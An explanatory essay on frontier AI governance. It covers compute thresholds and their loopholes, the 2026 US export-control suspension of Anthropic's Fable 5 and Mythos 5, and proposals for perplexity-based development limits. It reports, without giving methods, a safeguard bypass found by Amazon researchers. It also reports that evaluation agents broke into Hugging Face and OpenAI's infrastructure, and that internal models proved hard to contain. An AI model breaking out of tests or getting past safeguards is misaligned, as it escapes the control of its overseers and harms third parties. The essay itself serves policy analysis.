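Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure can justify a duty that is light and reversible, but that a burdensome or permanent duty needs a better measure. They compare a compute threshold to the first step in the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. The agency carries out a full assessment only if it does.

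Compute suits the first step because developers know roughly how much a large training run will use before it starts, since such runs are expensive and carefully planned. Outsiders can also check the figure, since a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the customer's code or data. Benchmark scores are available only later, and a developer can lower a particular score without making the model much less capable, whereas reducing compute makes a model less capable if the methods stay the same.

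A compute threshold also spares small developers from regulation. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the computation for a training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, on optimistic assumptions about chip prices. Few universities or start-ups could afford either. This protection weakens over time because the computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

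Heim and Koessler argue that compute alone should not determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs. They accept a few precautions based on compute, such as strong security during a large training run, but think companies should be able to drop them if tests show that the model is safe enough. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) draws a similar distinction. Its defence of thresholds applies mainly to duties such as registration, where a badly placed threshold would at worst give some companies unnecessary paperwork. Rules that prevent a developer from deploying a model would require carefully weighing their benefits and drawbacks.

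European and American lawmakers were right to count the compute used for reinforcement learning toward their thresholds. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, so a count that leaves it out could miss a large and growing part of the total. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining is therefore outdated. They gave it because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining and, with one exception, no more than about 14%.

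### Hooker's critique

The best-known criticism of these thresholds comes from the computer scientist Sara Hooker. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker points out that no government had given a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. To justify a threshold, a government would have to predict the scale at which a particular danger appears. Hooker doubts that scaling laws allow this, especially several years ahead, which is how far governments need to forecast.

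Hooker also argues that the relation between compute and ability changes too fast for a fixed threshold. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score from a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. A count of operations also does not show whether a model has had safety training.

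The executive order's lower compute threshold for biology models was an imperfect measure of risk. A model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing a new kind of risk. A developer could also have avoided the threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data, even if the resulting model was just as good at biology.

The leaderboard results are weaker evidence than they look, because they mostly compare newer models with older ones. They show that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but when two models come out in the same month, the larger one may still be more capable. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds on this ground, arguing that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. That described the field well when GPT-4 was the leading model, but it is less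 certain now that Kaplan has disclosed that some of Anthropic's frontier models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper raises relevant problems but lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribes the existing rules. The executive order mostly required reports, and the AI Act lets a provider show that its model is harmless. Both sides consider compute a poor measure of risk, so their dispute is largely about how much its errors matter.

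Their reply works well for harmless models above a threshold, because the developer only has to do some tests and paperwork, and in Europe it can argue for an exemption. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model if it learns of it, but the state laws give regulators no equivalent power. Heim and Koessler expected compute to become a worse guide only gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. Regulators have not done so, and the European threshold still dates from 2023.

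Adjusting a compute threshold is hard because there are good reasons to move it in either direction. If training methods keep becoming about six times as efficient each year, a regulator would have to lower the threshold more than 200-fold over three years to keep covering models with the same abilities. The threshold would then cover a great many models, most of them probably harmless. A regulator interested only in the most advanced models would instead raise it as training runs grew.

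Hooker proposes replacing the fixed compute threshold with a relative one. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models on an index that combined compute with tests for relevant risks. This would keep the number of models to examine manageable and adapt to new methods. But a developer could not know before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on test results and on what competitors released. A relative threshold is therefore better suited to choosing finished models for inspection than to requiring security measures before a training run begins.

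### Loopholes

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues against thresholds because they give developers another reason to find ways to use less compute. This effect is probably small when crossing a threshold brings only light duties, since developers already have a strong reason to save tens of millions of dollars on a training run. It would be larger if crossing a threshold could delay a release.

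Pistillo and Villalobos looked at four techniques that could keep a capable model below a threshold, and estimated how much compute each could replace.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Noticeable gain (about 2%) once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute | Count it above 15% |
| Reusing another model, for example by distillation | Saves up to about 10-fold | Adjust the total for the saving |
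| Enlarging a trained model and training it further | Saves 20% to 76% | Adjust the total for the saving |
| Extra computation during use | 100 to 1,000 times as much can replace about 100-fold in training | Take inference into account |

They warn that the experiments behind these figures had other purposes, so the estimates are rough. Even so, the second technique could easily let developers avoid a threshold. A developer that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model on a stronger model's outputs might match the performance that would otherwise take 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The definition in New York's law does not mention the stronger model's compute, so the new model would probably stay well below the threshold.

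The European rules are stricter on this point. Under the guidelines, the compute that went into an original model counts toward the total for a distilled or compressed version, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company can easily apply this rule when it makes both versions, but it may be unable to calculate its total if the original belongs to a competitor that keeps its training compute secret.

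In Europe, people who modify a model that someone else has released become legally responsible as providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The rule sensibly spares ordinary businesses that adapt a model to their own work, but it also spares people who remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, because doing so takes far less compute. The legal duties then stay with the original provider, which no longer controls the copy.

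None of these laws counts the computation used when customers run a model. Ord points out that a rule counting it would depend on how each person uses the model, which the developer cannot know in advance. He suggests that adding a second, lower training threshold alongside 10^26 FLOP might make compute thresholds workable. The lower threshold would cover more of the models that become dangerous with heavy use, but it would also cover more models that never become dangerous.

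### Regulating developers instead of models

In 2025 Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that frontier AI regulation should apply to large developers rather than individual models. Regulators could identify these developers by, for instance, their annual spending on AI research and development. A company could not escape such a rule by training a model more efficiently. The rule could also cover risks that are not tied to any one model, such as poor security or the use of unreleased models to automate research.

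Anthropic's spending on computing is a far more reliable sign that it is a leading developer than the size of its typical training run is.

A small company can make a dangerous model, especially if it starts from published weights or another model's outputs. A law based on spending would not cover that company, and it might burden a large company whose AI products are harmless. Research spending is also hard to define, because a company can say the same chips are used to serve customers or to run experiments.

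California and New York have adopted only part of this approach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how New York replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with a revenue-based one, but the $500 million revenue test applies in addition to the 10^26 threshold. A company that keeps every model below 10^26 operations has no duties under either law, whatever its revenue, and one that crosses the threshold once does not have to publish risk assessments for its smaller models. Applying the laws to companies that meet either condition would close this gap, but it would also cover many large companies that build no advanced models.

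### Models of 2026 above and below the thresholds

Outsiders can place few of this year's leading models above or below the legal compute thresholds with confidence, because developers seldom publish the necessary figures. The table gives the best available estimates.

| Model | Training compute | EU threshold (10^25) | US state threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | About 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in pretraining | Below | Below |
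| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Less than 10^26 FLOP | Probably above | Below |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Undisclosed; one outside guess is 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Almost certainly above | Possibly above |
| Leading OpenAI and Google models | Undisclosed | Almost certainly above | Unknown |

Trinity Large is the easiest to place, since its developer has published both its active parameter count and the amount of training data. Later training would have to use more than six times as much compute as pretraining to bring the model above 10^25 FLOP. Published weights alone are not enough to place a model, because anyone who downloads them can count the parameters but not the training tokens or the amount of reinforcement learning. A model with 50 billion active parameters takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain on 30 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^25 on 40 trillion, so a moderate error in estimating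 the data can put it on the wrong side of the European threshold.

The placement of most Claude models relies on Kaplan's statement, which gives an upper limit but no exact totals. They probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars, several times Heim and Koessler's estimate for a run of that size. If the state laws count compute the same way Kaplan does, most Claude models released in 2026 are not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic still publishes risk assessments for many of them under its own policy, which it can change.

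The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, by contrast, catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed it by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26 FLOP. The second figure may be too high if other developers can also stay at the frontier with smaller training runs. The first is already a practical concern because the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If all 165 models were on sale in Europe, each member of a unit that size would have four or five to examine.

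## US government control of releases in 2026

No US law that uses compute thresholds lets a regulator block a model because it is dangerous. But in June 2026 the federal government used export-control law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, which led the company to withdraw them for everyone. Two weeks later the government persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Both steps came within a month of an executive order that promised a voluntary system.

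### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had wanted few rules for AI developers, but his administration began to reconsider after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials disagreed for weeks about how strict and how compulsory government testing should be. According to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), the White House pulled an earlier version of the order after technology executives had gathered for the signing.

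The text that Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models". Unlike President Biden's 2023 order, it contains no compute threshold. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking abilities and set the level at which a model is covered. Abilities in biology do not affect whether a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach the level, after consulting other officials.

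Agencies also had to design a framework that lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners with officials. Because this period comes before the first limited release, the public may wait longer than 30 days.

One section of the order states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This keeps officials from claiming licensing power under the order, but it does not remove powers they already have under other laws.

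The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the definition was too narrow or the review was too short. The dispute with Anthropic began ten days after the signing, when agencies still had seven weeks to write the definition and the framework.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

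Anthropic released the two models on 9 June, Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and others had helped the company attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

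Security officials were already uneasy about who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, which officials approved, and later told them it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when officials asked. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

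Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround during a White House call on another subject. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he stressed to Bessent that other companies' models also worried him.

The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in any country. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. Its other models stayed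 available.

The two sides disagree about what happened during those hours. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Amodei had called the bypass a minor risk and refused to fix it (Albergotti 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the first call had included only a request to take Fable down, with no details, and that the company never refused to fix the bypass (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

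### The return of the models

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use it without a licence. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

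Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to stop the behaviour that Amazon had reported. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

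Lutnick also attached conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. In its announcement, Anthropic promised government testers computing power for tests and earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security.

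### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, then asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

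The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says that the government had approved them, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says only that OpenAI had told the government about their participation. Testing continued during the preview. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company did not prefer this arrangement for the long term. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July and that OpenAI released the model the next day.

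| Model | First release | Withdrawal | Limited access | General access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June, to everyone | 12 June | None | From 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June, to selected partners | 12 June | From 26 June, for approved organisations | Never planned |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, to about 20 companies | None | 26 June to 9 July | From 9 July |

The request delayed general access to GPT-5.6 by 13 days. Fable 5 was on sale for just over three days and then unavailable for more than 18.

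### Access to a model as an export

Lutnick's letter cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department may put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under its export regulations, the department may also require a single company to get a licence if an item could reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It can impose this requirement in a private "is-informed" letter that takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

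Both powers concern exports, and lawyers disagree about whether letting a foreigner query a hosted model counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A company that gave a foreign national a model's weights would probably be making a deemed export. Fable users receive only the model's answers, and the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls.

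Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the department's theory strained. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology does not release it. The department might reply that access gives the technology away because a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. But the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national the version of a program that customers run as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

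The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. That argument supports blocking those answers. To justify cutting foreigners off from the model's other answers, the government would also have to show that the filters were unreliable, which the two sides dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover it.

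The order's worldwide scope is harder to defend than the concern behind it. The regulation is about military intelligence in particular countries, but the order also covered people such as the Canadian staff of Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

### The government's reasons

The suspension could make sense to officials even if they did not consider Amazon's finding a catastrophe in itself. Anthropic had said that the underlying model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using this ability, and outsiders had got past some of them within three days. Officials could not be sure how much further a foreign intelligence service would get. They could lift the suspension later, but they could not take back anything such a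 service had already learned.

Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues from an export lawyer's point of view that if a bypass might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards. That is a good reason for a short suspension on incomplete evidence, but it weakens the longer the government has had to examine the evidence.

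The reason for including Mythos 5 was different because the reported bypass concerned Fable. According to Albergotti's source, the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. If so, better filters on the public version would not have solved the problem, and the government needed control over who used Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass and the export controls.

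Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessing models was CAISI's job. He acknowledged that the departments of State, Defense and Energy had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to.

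The suspension also disrupted security work. The organisations that had been using Mythos to repair their software lost access to it for at least two weeks, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the suspension.

### Comparable models elsewhere

Anthropic's main technical objection was that the bypass added almost nothing to what people could already do. Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reports that all eight other models it tested on the demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model.

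These results suggest that the marginal risk of the reported outputs was close to zero. They do not rule out worse outputs from the bypass, because a strong model and a weak one can give the same answer to an easy question and very different answers to a hard one. Administration officials told FOX Business that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic says that it exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. More public evidence supports Anthropic's claim, since the company named the models it compared, while officials described the danger in general terms.

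Anthropic also argued that if every narrow bypass were grounds for a recall, no leading developer could release anything, because all current safeguards have such weaknesses. The government ultimately did not hold to that standard, since it let Fable return with a classifier that still misses a small share of attempts at one known bypass technique, and with no assurance that other techniques would not be found.

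### Unpublished criteria and unequal treatment

Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic did not specify the security concern, and the public learned the letter's wording only when Bloomberg published it four days later. Public law did not define how serious a bypass had to be to justify a recall, or what repair would be enough. Just Security called on the department to publish guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it, and how likely other models were to face the same treatment. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

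There are reasons to keep some of the criteria secret. A published hacking benchmark could show attackers what the government worries about, and developers could train their models to score just below the limit. Neither reason applies to procedural rules, such as who decides, how quickly, and what right of appeal there is.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies have begun developing a public scale to rate the severity of bypasses. The draft rates a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires and how easily others could obtain the technique. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right. The scale would at least give both sides specific criteria to debate, though the companies writing it have an interest in keeping their models on sale.

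Some critics suspect that Anthropic suffered for its politics. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute.

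The request to OpenAI suggests that hostility toward Anthropic was not the government's only motive, because within two weeks a company on better terms with the administration also had to hold back a model. But OpenAI received a request before its launch and could plan around it, while Anthropic received a legal order after a launch that officials had reportedly approved. Timing explains part of this difference, since nobody had reported a bypass of GPT-5.6's safeguards when OpenAI agreed to the preview. The public evidence doesn't establish how much Anthropic's bad relationship with the administration contributed.

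### The unpublished framework and the debate over licensing

The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to read it and whether it restricted sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to AISI, which tests American models before release. In November, The Information reported that officials were still withholding the details ("Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework").

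The signatories of the White House Accord of 29 September made four commitments. The accord sets no penalty for breaking them, so it gave the government no new legal way to stop a release.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the system is voluntary in name only, because the administration decides what requirements a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it, and what happened to Anthropic deters other companies from resisting. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model. It objects to secret control by the president alone, which could favour political allies or companies in which the president's family has invested. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

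Kessler's testimony supports part of this argument. When asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. Knowing this gives developers a strong reason to volunteer.

The arrangement still lacks many features of an ordinary licensing system. No published rule requires developers to apply, the government has no deadline to answer, and regulators have no set standard for rejecting a model. Developers therefore have more freedom than under formal licensing if officials take no interest in their models, but less protection if officials do. Anthropic favours giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress sets out a transparent and fair process, and Amodei has since proposed legislation of that kind.

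### Ability, safeguards and compute

None of these decisions visibly depended on training compute. The executive order selects models by hacking ability, Lutnick's letter named two models, and the source who explained the request to OpenAI referred to capability and safeguards. A compute threshold could not have separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because they are the same model.

The government focused on models according to how capable they were. Officials left Anthropic's weaker models alone, even though the company said those models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. The officials were evidently worried about what Fable could do beyond the reported examples. The comparison with Mythos drew their attention to GPT-5.6 before any outsider had used it.

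After singling out a model, the government decided who got access, and when, based on its confidence in the safeguards and the users. Approved organisations regained access to the less protected Mythos 5 four days before the government cleared the heavily protected Fable 5 for the public. Anthropic reported no change to the underlying model between 12 June and 1 July. It had added a classifier and accepted Lutnick's conditions, which all concerned the company's future conduct. If CAISI had already considered the original safeguards very strong, as Anthropic says, the company's promises may have mattered as much as the new classifier.

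## Limits on development instead of release

The US government's interventions in June 2026 concerned finished models that companies wanted to offer to customers. By then a developer has already tested the model and probably used it internally, and a dangerous model can do harm during either. Some researchers and executives therefore want to limit what developers build, or how fast they build it. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested using pretraining loss for this purpose, which would give scaling laws a more direct role than they have had in any known release decision.

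### Harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR described the attack the next month in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration". Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure during evaluations on 19 July, according to a company report linked in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). Limits on customers' access could not have prevented these break-ins, because OpenAI itself was using the agents.

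A company can also use an unreleased model to speed up work on its successors. Kinniment and colleagues found that even public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. If a company withholds a stronger model from customers but lets its own researchers use it, the next model may arrive sooner, while outsiders know less about both.

On 24 November, Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

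Restricting release still protects against misuse by outsiders, since a criminal who wants a model's help needs access to it. It does little about a model that breaks out of a test, or about research that moves faster than the developer can check the results. To address those dangers, a limit has to take effect before the developer starts using the model, and ideally before training ends. Until training ends, the developer has no finished model to test and has to rely on forecasts.

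### Pachocki's proposal

Calls for such limits grew during 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) points out that this left open how to measure the pace.

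In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining as the training of a compressor. A program that predicts a text well can store it in less space by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. Pachocki thinks that most other techniques in AI development harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining, and that progress in compression is therefore the thing to track.

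OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. It reports the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. The table lists the main figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the perplexity each implies.

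| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model or expected abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that began solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | Further "transformative capabilities", of unknown kinds |

A model with a log-perplexity of 0.69, about the natural logarithm of 2, is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. A compressor built on it would need one bit per token, compared with 1.10 for one built on the model at 0.76 and 1.43 for one built on GPT-3.5. These log-perplexities are not comparable with the loss of about 1.94 that the original formula predicts for Chinchilla. They are much lower, probably in large part because code follows strict rules and repeats itself.

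Pachocki wants developers to have agreed on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and how to look for holes in the arguments for their safety, by the time anyone first uses one. That wording would cover use inside the company. Pachocki also proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit.

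A limit on loss has some advantages over a compute threshold. If a developer finds a better architecture or better data and reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the limit still applies. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone for this reason. The developer can also forecast loss before a training run begins, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and plan a run that stops short of the limit. It could not do that with a test of hacking or biology, because it learns the results only by testing the model.

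A forecast of loss does not show what a model will be able to do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki concedes much of this, writing that the abilities to expect near 0.70 are unknown and that developers may not be testing for them yet. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities, and it could stop a harmless model or come too late to stop a dangerous one.

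It is also unclear what would justify moving past a limit. In a LessWrong comment, Zach Stein-Perlman writes that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume and that developers are unlikely to find a way soon. If Stein-Perlman is right, developers would either stay below the first limit for a long time or lower the standard of evidence under competitive pressure.

### The faster fall in 2026

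*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, plots the log-perplexity values OpenAI published for 13 models against time and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes 2.7 years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

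The size of the acceleration depends on how one fits the earlier trend. A Swedish report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. Much of the contrast comes from a long period in which OpenAI's loss barely fell. The loss dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2, almost three years later, was little better than GPT-4 on this measure. If GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, the loss fell about twice as fast in 2026 as in OpenAI's previous burst of pretraining progress, not seven times as fast.

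gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that fits this pattern. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of research and spare computing power in a few quick steps. gw does not claim to have established this, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it. If it is correct, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up, and someone who extends METR's steeper line will expect 0.70 too early. Anthropic's curve gives the idea some support. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 but with a less marked break, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

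OpenAI's chart plots its models by date, so it shows a trend over time and not a scaling law. Outsiders cannot tell from it how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

There are also doubts about the measurement. Developers have emphasized code more in recent models. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this makes a test on code misleading, since the newer models may have improved more at code than at other text. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small. It also may not have corrected for the change in tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the change would have hidden some progress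 during the flat years.

Measures of ability also did not speed up at the same time as loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence that three of four measures had sped up rather than following a single straight line from 2023 onward. Reasoning models appeared to be the cause. They showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. OpenAI's loss hardly changed when those models arrived. When it started falling quickly in 2026, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's capability index showed a matching change in trend.

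Three METR researchers have suggested a possible reason in a preliminary note, which Techkoll summarises. Models may also differ in how well they use long outputs, and improving that skill can raise benchmark scores without changing loss. OpenAI may have relied on reducing loss in some years and on improving this skill in others.

Some people want limits on development because they fear that AI is already accelerating it, so the timing of recent speedups matters to them. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration. Anthropic's may also come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which it could have adopted later than OpenAI did.

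### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, developers could game it, and it could push them towards more reinforcement learning.

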